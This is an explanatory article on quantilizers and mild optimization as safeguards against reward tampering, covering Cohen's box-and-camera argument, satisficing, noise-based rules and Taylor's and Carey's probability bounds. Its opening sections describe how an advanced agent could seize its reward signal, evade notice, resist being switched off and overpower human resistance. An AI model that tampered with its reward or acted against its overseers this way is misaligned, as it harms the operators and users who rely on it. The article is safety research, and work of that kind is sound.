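# Quantilizers and Mild Optimization as Safeguards Against Interference with Reward

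## Why would an agent interfere with its own reward, and what could milder optimization change?

A quantilizer is a proposed AI system that picks at random among the better-scoring options in a trusted range of behaviour, whereas a conventional design searches for the single highest-scoring option. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015 as a form of mild optimization, which means pursuing an objective with deliberately limited force so that extreme solutions are unlikely. Interference with reward is one such solution, because a system built to earn a high score may get a higher score by taking over the scoring than by doing the work.

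The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from a numerical score, called the reward. The agent takes actions, such as making a move in a game or writing a line of text, and receives observations and rewards. It learns how its actions affect the rewards that follow. A plan specifies what the agent will do in each situation that might arise. Because outcomes are uncertain, the agent ranks plans by expected reward, which is the average of the possible total rewards weighted by their probabilities. A maximizer is an agent that always picks the plan with the highest expected reward.

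### A box, a camera and a number

Michael Cohen, who worked on AI safety as a doctoral student at Oxford, uses a thought experiment to explain the problem in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In the thought experiment, a box has a screen that shows a number between 0 and 1, which is how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right. A camera points at the screen, software reads the digits, and a wire carries the result to the agent as its reward. The designers hope that the agent will make the world better by learning which actions raise the number.

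This set-up assumes a perfect measure of how good the world is. In practice nobody has one, and a flawed measure causes its own problems. Cohen sets those problems aside to isolate one that would remain even with a perfect measure. The number has to reach the agent through some physical system, and the agent can act on physical systems.

The observed reward is the number the agent receives, and the true reward is the value that number was meant to represent. The two match while the camera has a clear view of the screen. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between "observed" and "intended" rewards in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. A reward intervention is an action or plan that takes control of how reward is produced, recorded or delivered, instead of doing the task the reward was meant to measure. Taping a card with a "1" on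 it over the lens would be a crude example.

Researchers also call this wireheading or reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues compare it to a 1954 experiment in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres pressed the button that delivered the current and forgot to eat and sleep. Reward hacking is a broader term that also covers exploiting a badly chosen score without tampering with it, as when the boat in a racing video game collects items instead of racing. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the part of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement itself. It concludes that a better-designed score would fix problems like the boat's, but that preventing tampering requires a system in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal. Cohen's box illustrates this, because its score is already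 perfect and redesigning it could not prevent tampering.

### From two explanations to control of the number

Researchers had observed that reward-maximizing agents have a motive to tamper with their reward well before Cohen worked on the problem. For instance, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) starts from the claim that such agents have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) also explains how an agent would come to believe that tampering would increase its reward.

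Cohen starts by assuming that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. An agent would need this ability to score well in, for example, a series of unfamiliar video games with fifty attempts at each. It would have to use the first attempts to guess what earns points and check those guesses.

In the box example, at least two hypotheses fit every reward the agent has received. Reward could equal the number on the screen, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number the camera reads, which is the proximal model. The designers want the agent to believe the distal model. But both models fit because the camera has always read the screen correctly, and more history of the same kind will never show which one is right.

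The argument requires that the agent not dismiss the proximal model as far-fetched, and whether it does depends on its task. For a program that only plays chess, "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and a result that somebody could alter, and Cohen expects such a program to ignore the second theory. An agent that works in the wider world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds almost no complexity.

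The agent can then test its two models by slipping a sheet of paper with a different number between the screen and the camera and seeing which number arrives as reward. Cohen makes the nontrivial assumptions that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognizing the value of information, and that it can run some such experiment without giving up much reward. If the agent cared only about its next five rewards, or thought one model a billion times likelier than the other, testing would not be worthwhile. But with a long future ahead and two plausible models, the agent easily gains more from a brief experiment than it loses.

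Reward follows the paper, so the distal model is false. Cohen and colleagues stress that no test could rule out the proximal model, since the agent learns about its reward only through the signal it receives. As a remedy, one of the podcast's hosts suggested holding up false numbers during training and telling the agent that these do not count. Cohen replied that this correction must also reach the agent through some channel. If an operator presses a button to cancel a reward, the agent can adopt the theory that reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody has pressed the button. He conceded that enough such complications might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and said he would like to see people study that.

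An agent that believes the proximal model can raise the number more reliably by controlling what the camera sees than by improving the world. Covering the lens for an afternoon would not be enough, because the operators would notice and switch the agent off, ending its reward. Over a long future, the best plan protects the camera, the wire and the power supply from anyone who might interfere. This effort has no natural stopping point. In Cohen's example, an agent that has cut the risk of losing its maximal reward to one in a million will still act to reduce it to one in ten million.

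This last step assumes that such a plan exists among the actions open to the agent, and that the agent can find it and carry it out against human resistance. Cohen thinks that a rich enough set of actions probably contains one. He treats the resistance as a game in which people would try to use some of the available energy to grow food, the agent would try to use all of it to guard its reward, and a sufficiently advanced player beats a weaker one wherever winning is possible. The argument therefore depends heavily on how advanced the agent is. Cohen allowed that sufficiently advanced agents might be another 80 years away, though he thought a wait that long unlikely.

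### Where the argument can fail

Cohen acknowledges that his conclusion depends on its assumptions. He has designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning, and he thinks this is why it might be safe. But he claims that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning, without special effort to avoid the problem, seems likely to produce agents that satisfy the assumptions.

A more basic objection, which the podcast's hosts took from Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target", is that trained agents need not care about reward at all. On this view, reward is a tool for selecting agents during training, much as a breeder picks the best dog of a litter without the dogs ever learning that there was a contest. Cohen again answered with the video games. An agent that must learn on the job what counts as success has to treat some observation as evidence about its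 goal, and it can interfere with the physical source of that observation, whether or not we call it reward. This seems right for agents that keep learning their goals as they work. It has much less force for a system that training has fitted to one narrow task, such as the chess program, and Cohen concedes that the tampering hypothesis never arises there.

The hosts also raised evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success without making most of them consciously pursue it. Cohen called evolution a slow optimizer that learns only from what actually happens. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate such new situations in advance. This last claim is a forecast about future algorithms, and a reader can reasonably doubt it while accepting the rest of the argument.

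Cohen doubts that weaker agents would attempt interventions that fall short of seizing everything, since any behaviour that looks bad gets an agent switched off. But this deterrent works only if somebody notices the behaviour. An agent that raised its reward reading by a few hundredths, in a system that nobody audits, would not be deterred, and it would still have broken the link between observed and true reward.

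Small simulations confirm the incentive, within limits. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealized learning agents, includes a grid world where one tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10<sup>16</sup>, the largest number the program can handle. This is far more than the agent could earn by following the rules. The programmers put the tile within easy reach, so the demonstration illustrates what reward maximization favours when such an intervention is available, but not how often real environments offer one. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the agents of the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, and expected the problem to become more common as capability grew.

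### Why one bad plan is enough

Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal, one it pursues as a means to reward, when it can bring about an event and that event raises its observed reward. If even one plan meets both conditions and scores higher than the alternatives, a maximizer will choose it.

Suppose a maximizer chooses among ten million plans, exactly one of which is a reward intervention. The best honest plan has an expected reward of 0.8. The intervention yields 1 if it works and 0 if the operators catch the agent and switch it off, so its expected reward equals its probability of success. The maximizer therefore does honest work if that probability is 0.79, but is certain to intervene if it is 0.81. The 9,999,999 honest plans don't prevent this, because a maximizer picks the plan with the highest expected reward regardless of how many plans of each kind there are.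 An agent that picked uniformly at random from the same plans would have a one in ten million chance of intervening, whatever the intervention's probability of success.

The jump at 0.8 also makes testing less reliable. Perfect conduct below the threshold is little evidence of how the agent will behave above it, and the agent crosses the threshold by becoming more skilled, which is what developers are working towards. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues observe in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) that better systems can be less likely to do what their designers meant, because they are better at finding loopholes. A maximizer would also keep using a loophole once it had one. Amodei, Olah and colleagues point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that an agent with an easy route to high reward "won't be inclined to stop".

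### Asking for less

If the trouble comes from searching for the very highest score, a system that searched less hard might avoid it. Taylor developed this idea at MIRI in a 2015 paper on quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* introduced it with the example of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. In July 2016, MIRI presented a wider research agenda by Taylor and colleagues in another post headed *New paper* (2016). The agenda lists mild optimization as one of eight open problems: how to build systems that pursue a goal "without trying too hard" and stop once they have achieved it pretty well.

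Setting a modest goal does not solve the problem, because even when the goal has a ceiling, the agent can always make it a little more likely that it has reached it. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips, which then uses every resource it can get to make sure that it really has made 1,000 and that its sensors work. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes the same effect in a system told to paint one car pink. The system still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance.

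Another idea is satisficing, where the agent accepts any plan that clears a set threshold. This permits mild plans but doesn't favour them. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, the task is to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan the system considers may be to make as many as physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it clears the threshold. According to Arbital, a satisficer could also rebuild itself as a maximizer, since that would clear the threshold too.

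*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents that received a signal for relieving an internal need, with a provable cap on the total they could collect. The agents could also relieve the need directly, and those trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did so in two tasks and left both unsolved. Solving the tasks was optimal at every setting the experimenters checked, so the agents had learned a suboptimal policy, and maximization cannot explain the result. A cap on reward therefore does not keep a learning agent from interfering with its reward signal. A modest penalty for the shortcut restored the intended behaviour, which is encouraging where designers know in advance what the shortcut is.

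Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that many AI systems were mild optimizers only because they lacked the resources to optimize harder, and that this would become harder to rely on as the systems improved. A lasting safeguard has to make an agent unlikely to choose extreme plans even when it can find them.

Taylor proposes building that safeguard from a base distribution, a trusted probability distribution over actions or plans. It might weight each action by how likely a human worker would be to take it. People whose job is to raise the number on the screen would hardly ever cover the camera, so a random draw from their behaviour would hardly ever be an intervention. A quantilizer draws only from the part of the distribution with the highest expected reward, because a draw from the whole distribution would be no better than ordinary human work. But successful interventions also score high,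 so any ranking by observed reward will place them near the top. Can an agent draw from the top of a trusted distribution and still keep interventions rare?

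## How does a quantilizer choose what to do?

An agent can draw from the top of a trusted distribution and still rarely interfere with its reward, provided that interventions were very rare in that distribution to begin with. Taylor's rule has four steps:

1. Take the base distribution.
2. Estimate the expected reward of each action and rank the actions from highest to lowest.
3. Go down the ranking, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches the quantile fraction q. Discard everything below that point.
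4. Draw one action at random from what is left, in proportion to the base probabilities.

The fraction q is a share of probability, not of the number of actions. If human workers take the same action on one day in ten, that action alone can fill the top tenth, while a thousand very rare actions might fill hardly any of it.

In the second step, the agent can use all its skill to predict what its actions will do, and only the choice in the last two steps is mild.

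### Working out the probabilities

Suppose there are four actions and q is 0.2.

| Action | Expected reward | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 5% | 25% |
| B | 0.7 | 10% | 50% |
| C | 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| D | 0.2 | 60% | 0% |

A and B together hold 15% of the base probability, so the top 20% includes both of them and 5 percentage points of C's probability. Dividing each share by 0.2 makes the probabilities add up to one. The average reward rises from 0.36 under the base distribution to 0.70.

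B is still twice as likely as A, although A scores higher. Once an action is fully inside the top fraction, a higher score doesn't make it more likely to be chosen. Giving A a higher probability would move the quantilizer further from the behaviour that the designers trust.

The general formula appears in Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, which restates Taylor's definition. The threshold is the lowest score for which the actions scoring above it have a total base probability of at most q. Writing D(a) for the base probability of action a, and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer:

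- Q(a) = D(a) / q, if a ranks above the threshold action.
- Q(a) = 1 − (total D of all higher-ranked actions) / q, if a is the threshold action.
- Q(a) = 0, if a ranks below it.

For C, the second line gives 1 − 0.15/0.2, or 25%. An action that straddles the threshold therefore gets only the probability left over from the actions ranked above it, so no action becomes more than 1/q times (here, five times) as likely as it was in the base distribution.

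A quantilizer also needs a way to order actions with the same expected reward. Carey follows Taylor in ordering them arbitrarily. Suppose C is really two actions, C1 with a base probability of 20% and C2 with 5%, and both have an expected reward of 0.5. Whichever comes first gets the whole remaining 25%, and the other gets nothing.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a version that needs no such ordering. The tied actions share the remainder in proportion to their base probabilities:

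Q(a) = [D(a) / total D of the tied actions] × [q − total D of the actions above them] / q

This gives C1 a probability of 20% and C2 5%. Both methods give the same average reward and stay within the limit of 1/q. But if C2 were a reward intervention, an unlucky ordering would make it five times as likely as it was among human workers, while sharing in proportion would leave its probability unchanged.

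Ties could be common in practice, since many tasks cap the reward or are scored pass/fail. If 30% of the base distribution passes and q is 0.1, Turner and Tadepalli's closed form draws from the whole passing 30%, and no action becomes more than about 3.3 times as likely as under the base distribution. Taylor's arbitrary ordering would select a third of the passing probability and make those actions ten times as likely, so the closed form seems the better default.

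### Between imitation and optimization

At q = 1, the quantilizer draws from the entire base distribution, so the ranking has no effect and the agent just imitates. As q approaches 0, it picks the best action that has nonzero base probability. With the four actions above, this happens once q is 5% or less, because A alone then fills the top fraction.

This second limit is close to a maximizer but not always the same. Suppose there is a fifth action with an expected reward of 5 that no human worker would take, so its base probability is zero. A maximizer would take it, but a quantilizer never would, however small q is. The difference disappears if the base distribution gives every possible action some tiny probability, as a statistical model of human behaviour might well do.

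MIRI describes a quantilizer with a human base distribution as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It can do better than the average human worker because it more often does what workers do on their best days, but it cannot choose an action that the base distribution leaves out.

The formula requires an explicit base distribution, which nobody can write down for human behaviour. In Carey's experiments, the quantilizer instead ranked recorded demonstrations by reward, kept the top fraction, and trained a model to imitate those. Carey warns that such a model only approximates the distribution in the formula, so it may do worse than the theory predicts. The wiki entry *Quantilization* (last edited by Mateusz Bagiński in 2024) describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

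### A thousand plans

Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans for a task, each with a base probability of one in a thousand. 999 of them are ordinary plans that do the work with varying success. Their expected rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and their observed and true rewards agree. The remaining plan alters the reward record, so its observed reward is 1, but its true reward is 0 because the work never gets done. The intervention probability p, the chance that one draw from the base distribution is a reward intervention, is therefore 0.1%.

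At q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the top 100 plans. These are the intervention, which ranks first, and the 99 best ordinary plans, whose rewards run from about 0.81 to 0.9. Each has a base probability of 0.001, and dividing by 0.1 gives each a 1% chance of being chosen.

| Way of choosing | Chance of intervention | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw from the base distribution | 0.1% | 0.451 | 0.450 |
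| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1% | 0.857 | 0.847 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Ranking by observed reward keeps the intervention and makes it ten times as likely as it was. The 99 ordinary plans that share the top tenth with it protect the operators. The quantilizer also gives up fairly little, because even an agent that knew to avoid the intervention could get at most 0.9.

The size of the false reward does not affect the plan's chance of being chosen. If altering the record produced a reading of a million, the plan would still rank first and still have a 1% chance.

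The quantilizer also makes the sudden change that makes maximizers hard to test much smaller. As the agent gets better at altering the record without being caught, the plan's expected reward rises, and a maximizer switches to the plan at 0.9. The quantilizer's chance of intervening also jumps, but only from 0 to 1%, when the plan's expected reward passes about 0.81 and the plan enters the top 100. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how much damage the plan would do.

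In a 2023 post listed in *Quantilization*, Alex Altair asks why not discard the very top of the ranking as well. In this example the intervention ranks first, so discarding the top ten plans would remove it with almost no other loss. But this works only if the designers know roughly where interventions rank. If the agent thought it had an 85% chance of getting away with altering the record, the plan would rank around 57th. Discarding the top ten would then leave it among the 90 remaining plans and slightly raise its chance of being chosen, to 1.1%.

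### Why the rule needs no list of forbidden actions

A more familiar safeguard is to forbid the agent from tampering with the reward record. The designers would also have to anticipate every other way to inflate the reward, such as covering the camera or persuading an operator to enter a higher number, and a capable agent might find one they missed.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the alternative with a heap of apples. If the heap is large and only one apple is rotten, an apple picked at random is very likely to be fine, even if nobody knows which one is rotten. Similarly, designers can trust a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it. They need to believe that the observed reward is not far wrong on average across the base distribution, which they can do without knowing how wrong it is for any single action.

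A quantilizer first sorts the apples by how good they look, then picks one at random from the best-looking tenth. If rot happens to make an apple shine, the rotten apple will be in that tenth, but so will 99 others, so the quantilizer has only a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. An agent that always took the shiniest apple would take the rotten one every time.

The same reasoning covers harms nobody has thought of. In MIRI's example, a system told to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal disease. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose this plan, even if its designers never anticipated it, because people working on cancer would almost never do such a thing and the plan therefore has a tiny base probability. MIRI also applies the argument to delegation. A satisficer might turn its work over to a maximizer, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do so if such delegation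 is very rare in the base distribution.

This depends on few of the apples being rotten. If the 100 shiniest of the 1,000 apples were all rotten, they would make up the entire best-looking tenth, and the quantilizer would pick a rotten apple every time. A quantilizer also doesn't guarantee that a known intervention is avoided. It leaves a 1% chance in the example above, while a ban that works reduces the chance to zero. Designers could use both by giving the actions they already know to be harmful a base probability of zero and relying on the quantilizer for the rest.

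### Why adding noise to a maximizer is different

A quantilizer chooses at random, so it may look like a maximizer with some noise added. The most common way to add noise in reinforcement learning is the epsilon-greedy rule, which MathWorks describes in the documentation for its reinforcement learning software. With a small probability, epsilon, the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the action it expects to score highest. The random picks let the agent explore by trying new actions that might turn out well.

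In the thousand-plan example, an agent with an epsilon of 0.1 intervenes about 90% of the time, because that is how often it acts as a maximizer. Epsilon would have to be about 0.99 to lower its chance of intervening to the quantilizer's 1%. The agent would then choose almost entirely at random, and its true reward would average about 0.45. The quantilizer averages 0.85 at the same level of risk because it spreads its choice over many good plans, while the noisy maximizer picks either the top-scoring plan or a random one.

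The Boltzmann rule, also called softmax, is a smoother kind of noise, which Turner and Tadepalli analyse alongside quantilizers. It gives each option a probability proportional to e<sup>v/T</sup>, where v is the option's expected reward and T, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. With T at 0.1, this agent would alter the reward record about 2.4% of the time, which is not much worse than the quantilizer's 1%. But the Boltzmann probabilities depend on the size of a reward as well as its rank. If altering the record produced a reading of 2 instead of 1, the chance would rise to 99.8%, while the quantilizer's would stay the same. If an agent can write any number into its own reward record, then at any fixed temperature a large enough number makes it almost certain to alter the record.

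A quantilizer's safety comes from its base distribution, not from its randomness, and a careless choice of distribution removes it. Turner and Tadepalli show this with quantilizers that give every outcome the same base probability. They use a simplified Pac-Man game with three endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. For any assignment of rewards that makes the agent favour death, swapping the rewards among the endings gives two others that make it favour survival. They prove that maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution all have this tendency to stay alive and keep options open, which they call power-seeking.

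The thousand plans above are also equally likely, but only to keep the arithmetic simple. They represent plans that trusted workers might actually carry out, and only one is an intervention. There would be no reason to trust a uniform distribution over everything an agent could physically do, which might contain a far larger share of interventions.

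## How is the chance of interference bounded?

The chance that a quantilizer picks a reward intervention is at most p/q, where p is the probability that a draw from human behaviour is an intervention and q is the quantile fraction. If p is one in 100,000 and q is 0.01, the chance is at most one in 1,000. The bound holds because a quantilizer makes any single action at most 1/q times as likely as it is in human behaviour. The same limit also caps the expected harm that the observed reward leaves out.

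### From one action to all interventions

With D(a) and Q(a) as before, the limit is Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Carey proves it from the formula for Q, and there are only three places in the ranking to check:

- An action above the threshold action has Q(a) = D(a)/q, so it meets the limit exactly.
- An action below the threshold action has Q(a) = 0, which cannot exceed the limit.
- The threshold action gets the probability that the actions above it leave over, which is 1 − (total D of those actions)/q. Its own base probability and theirs add up to at least q, because it is the action at which the running total reaches q. So D(a) is at least q − (total D of the actions above). Dividing by q shows that D(a)/q is at least as large as the leftover probability.

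The likelihood ratio, an action's probability under the agent divided by its probability under the base distribution, is therefore at most 1/q.

The chance of an intervention is the sum of Q(a) over all the actions that are interventions. Each term is at most D(a)/q, and the base probabilities of the interventions add up to p, so the total is at most p/q. For a given p, the number of interventions doesn't affect the bound. A million ways to tamper with the camera, with a combined base probability of one in 100,000, have the same bound as a single way with that probability.

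The same argument bounds expected cost. Let c(a) be the nonnegative cost of action a. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions. Replacing each Q(a) with D(a)/q cannot lower the sum, and gives the base distribution's expected cost divided by q. MIRI gives the resulting limits as 10 times the base distribution's expected cost when q is 0.1 and 100 times when q is 0.01. The replacement step requires nonnegative costs because raising the probability of an action with negative cost lowers the sum.

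The cost bound also gives a floor for the true reward. Count as cost any amount by which an action's observed reward exceeds its true reward, and let k be the average of this cost over the base distribution. Then:

average true reward ≥ average observed reward − k/q

In the example with a thousand plans, only the plan that alters the reward record has a cost. Its cost is 1 and its base probability is 0.001, so k is 0.001. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer's average observed reward is 0.857 and k/q is 0.01, so the floor is 0.847, which is also the actual average. A larger false reading would not lower the floor, because it would raise the average observed reward and k/q by the same amount.

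The bound does not depend on the agent ranking its actions correctly. An agent with a badly mistaken model of the world might put poor plans in its top tenth and perform badly, but no action would become more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The limit also does not rise if the agent is more capable. The proofs do assume that the agent actually draws from Q. They also cover only one draw, so the chance of an intervention can build up over many decisions.

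### Why reward interventions are the hard case

For reward interventions, the upper bound is usually close to the actual chance, because an action that takes control of the reward tends to have a very high observed reward. Suppose every intervention ranks above every honest action. If p is no greater than q, all the interventions are in the top fraction, and each is chosen with its maximum probability, D(a)/q. The chance of an intervention is then exactly p/q. Once q falls to p, the top fraction contains only interventions and the chance is 1.

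Any action above the threshold gets the full probability D(a)/q, so an intervention can reach the bound without ranking first. The bound becomes loose only when the agent expects an intervention to fail so often, or to raise the reward so little, that it falls out of the top fraction. A developer cannot rely on this as the agent becomes more skilled.

Ordinary mistakes, by contrast, can be much rarer than the bound allows. Suppose 2% of human workers' plans contain a misspelled file name. Because the misspelling has no effect on the reward, these plans are spread evenly through the ranking and make up about 2% of the top tenth, while the bound permits 20%. If the misspelling usually lowered the reward, the top tenth would contain fewer than 2%, and the quantilizer would make this mistake less often than the workers do.

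*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about methods that limit how far a system may move from its starting behaviour. It assumes a limit on the gap between the measured and true scores at each distance, and derives a cap on the largest overestimate within a given distance. The cap describes the worst case and is "not a claim about what a particular optimizer will find". A system allowed to move further may still never reach behaviour where the score is badly wrong. An agent is much less likely to avoid reward interventions in this way, because the ranking itself moves it towards actions whose observed reward is too high.

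How much harm this does depends on how extreme the errors can be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the force of the adage "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target" depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. When the tail is long, optimizing the measure can make outcomes worse with respect to the goal. If an agent can write any number into its reward record, its possible errors have a long tail, even if its measure is accurate for nearly all actions.

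### Why no other rule guarantees more

Many rules could limit expected cost. For instance, an agent could imitate human workers half the time and maximize the other half. Taylor proved that none of these rules does better than a quantilizer when designers know only the base distribution and its expected cost. In the title of her September 2015 post, as listed in *Quantilization*, she says that quantilizers "maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint". This constraint requires the agent's expected cost to be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, for every possible assignment of costs to actions.

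In the proof, an adversary knows the probability that the agent gives each action. The adversary chooses how much harm each action does, subject only to the average harm over the base distribution being k. Harm assigned to a common action raises this average more than the same harm assigned to a rare one. The adversary therefore maximizes the agent's expected harm by making only the action with the highest likelihood ratio harmful.

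Suppose human workers take some action once in a thousand draws, the agent takes it once in ten, and k is 0.001. The adversary can give that action a cost of 1 and every other action a cost of 0. The average cost over the base distribution is then 0.001, as required, but the agent's expected cost is 0.1, a hundred times as much. In general, the adversary can make the agent's expected cost equal to k times the agent's highest likelihood ratio. A rule that guarantees an expected cost of at most k/q for every assignment of costs must therefore keep every likelihood ratio at or below 1/q.

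To earn as much observed reward as possible within these limits, the agent should give the highest-ranked action all the probability it is allowed, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. If a rule used a lower-ranked action while a higher-ranked one was still below its limit, moving some probability to the higher-ranked action would raise the average observed reward. Assigning probability in this order produces a quantilizer.

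The four actions from the earlier table show how much this can matter when k is 0.02. An agent that maximizes half the time and imitates the other half takes the best action 52.5% of the time, which is 10.5 times its base probability of 5%. Its average observed reward is 0.63, and the adversary can take away 0.02 × 10.5 = 0.21, leaving a guaranteed true reward of 0.42. A quantilizer with the same highest likelihood ratio also takes the best action 52.5% of the time, but it takes the second best the remaining 47.5%. Its average observed reward is about 0.81, and it can lose the same 0.21, leaving a guaranteed true reward of about 0.60.

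Taylor's theorem shows that for any rule there is a quantilizer that guarantees at least as much, but its q has to match the rule's highest likelihood ratio. A quantilizer with a badly chosen q can guarantee less than plain imitation, so choosing q is a separate problem.

A rule that gives any probability to an action the base distribution never contains has no guarantee, because such an action uses up none of the adversary's budget and the adversary can assign it any loss. Carey points out that this rules out a common way of combining imitation with optimization, which is to pick the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss from whichever action this method picks has no limit. According to Carey, all the published algorithms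 he knew of in 2019 that combined imitation with optimization used some kind of weighted sum, though they were not designed to cope with errors in the reward.

Designers who don't know which actions carry hidden costs can use the adversary to get a guarantee that holds wherever the costs turn out to be, without believing that nature is hostile. The guarantee is pessimistic, so someone who knew more could often do better. Someone who knew exactly which plans were interventions, for example, could pick the best of the others. A known ceiling on the cost would also help. If no action could cost more than 0.01, a maximizer would lose at most 0.01, whatever its likelihood ratio.

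For reward interventions, though, the pessimism seems reasonable. The adversary puts the cost on the actions that the agent has made much more likely, which are those with high observed reward. Interventions have high observed reward because they corrupt it. So the costs may well fall on the same actions even without an adversary.

Researchers still use adversaries of this kind. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) treats reward hacking as a problem of choosing the behaviour that does best against a worst-case reward, and gives a formula for that reward. In several test environments, agents trained this way had better worst-case performance than agents trained with earlier methods such as ORPO. Because the method optimizes worst-case performance, this is little evidence that real reward errors resemble an adversary's choices.

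### When the observed reward leaves out benefits as well as harms

Taylor's guarantee treats hidden effects as costs, which are never negative. But an action's true reward can also be higher than its observed reward, for example if the camera fails to register some useful work. Carey's main theoretical contribution is to work out what happens to the guarantee in such cases.

He writes the true reward of an action as U(a) + I(a), where U is the observed reward and I is the implicit reward, which covers everything the observed reward leaves out, good or bad. A robust reward problem consists of the available actions, the observed reward, the implicit rewards that designers consider possible, and the base distribution D, which comes from human demonstrations. The agent must choose a rule without knowing which possible implicit reward is the real one.

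No rule could guarantee any level of true reward if the implicit reward were unrestricted. Carey therefore requires the demonstrations to be k-adequate, which means that the average of I over the base distribution is at least −k. He reasons that a good teacher may leave a requirement out of the explicit instructions but must then demonstrate it properly. He judges each rule by the lowest average true reward that any implicit reward meeting this condition could produce. The best rule is the one with the highest minimum.

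The bound on the chance of interference depends on whether the implicit reward has a ceiling or a floor. In the table, c is zero or more, E<sub>D</sub>[U] is the average observed reward under the base distribution, E<sub>Q</sub>[U] is the average under the quantilizer, and max U is the highest observed reward of any action.

| Limit on the implicit reward | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
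|---|---|---|
| I(a) is at most c | A quantilizer | E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| I(a) is at least −c | A maximizer or an imitator, whichever figure is higher | max U − c, or E<sub>D</sub>[U] − k |
| None | An imitator | E<sub>D</sub>[U] − k |

With a ceiling of c = 0, the quantilizer's guarantee is the same as Taylor's. A higher ceiling weakens it, because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average. Suppose half of the base distribution has an implicit reward of +1 and the other half −1. The average is 0, so the demonstrations look harmless on average and k can be 0. If the harmful half also has the higher observed reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 samples only from that half, and its average implicit reward is −1. The formula also gives a loss of 1 × (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1.

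Even small hidden benefits can greatly weaken the guarantee. If any of the thousand plans can be worth up to 0.05 more than it scores, with k at 0.001 and q at 0.1, the last term in the formula is 0.45. The quantilizer's guarantee then falls from 0.847 to 0.397, below the imitator's 0.450. This loss is possible without any extreme plan. Each of the top 100 plans could be worth 0.46 less than it scores and each of the other 900 worth 0.05 more, with the average implicit reward still at −0.001. In this example, the quantilizer's guarantee beats the imitator's only if the ceiling on hidden benefits is below about 0.044.

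A floor on the implicit reward changes which rule is best. If an action's true value can be at most c below its score, a maximizer loses at most c and an imitator loses at most k. No rule in between has a better guarantee than the better of these two, because an adversary can place a very large benefit on the action whose probability the agent has reduced most relative to the base distribution. That benefit offsets a harm of c on every other action, so the demonstrations remain k-adequate. Carey's theorem, as printed, makes the stronger claim that both figures cap every rule's guarantee at once. That cannot be right, because a maximizer's guarantee can be higher than an imitator's, but his proof does support the weaker claim.

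Without a ceiling or a floor on the implicit reward, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. Any other rule takes some actions more often than the base distribution does and others less often. Suppose human workers choose equally between two actions, and the agent takes one of them 60% of the time. The adversary can give that action an implicit reward of −1,000,000 and the other +1,000,000. The rewards cancel out for the human workers, but the agent loses 200,000 on average. Larger rewards would make this loss as large as the adversary likes. In Carey's experiments, quantilizers still did better than maximizers, even on tasks where they had no theoretical guarantee.

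Reward interventions fall under the case where implicit reward has a ceiling. Taking control of the reward makes the observed reward too high, so an intervention's implicit reward is zero or negative, possibly with no useful lower bound. A quantilizer has its best guarantee in this case. But the ceiling must also hold for honest actions, which is harder to establish. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. For example, human workers might make many decisions with large good and bad effects that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer could keep the harmful decisions and lose the good ones that had balanced them.

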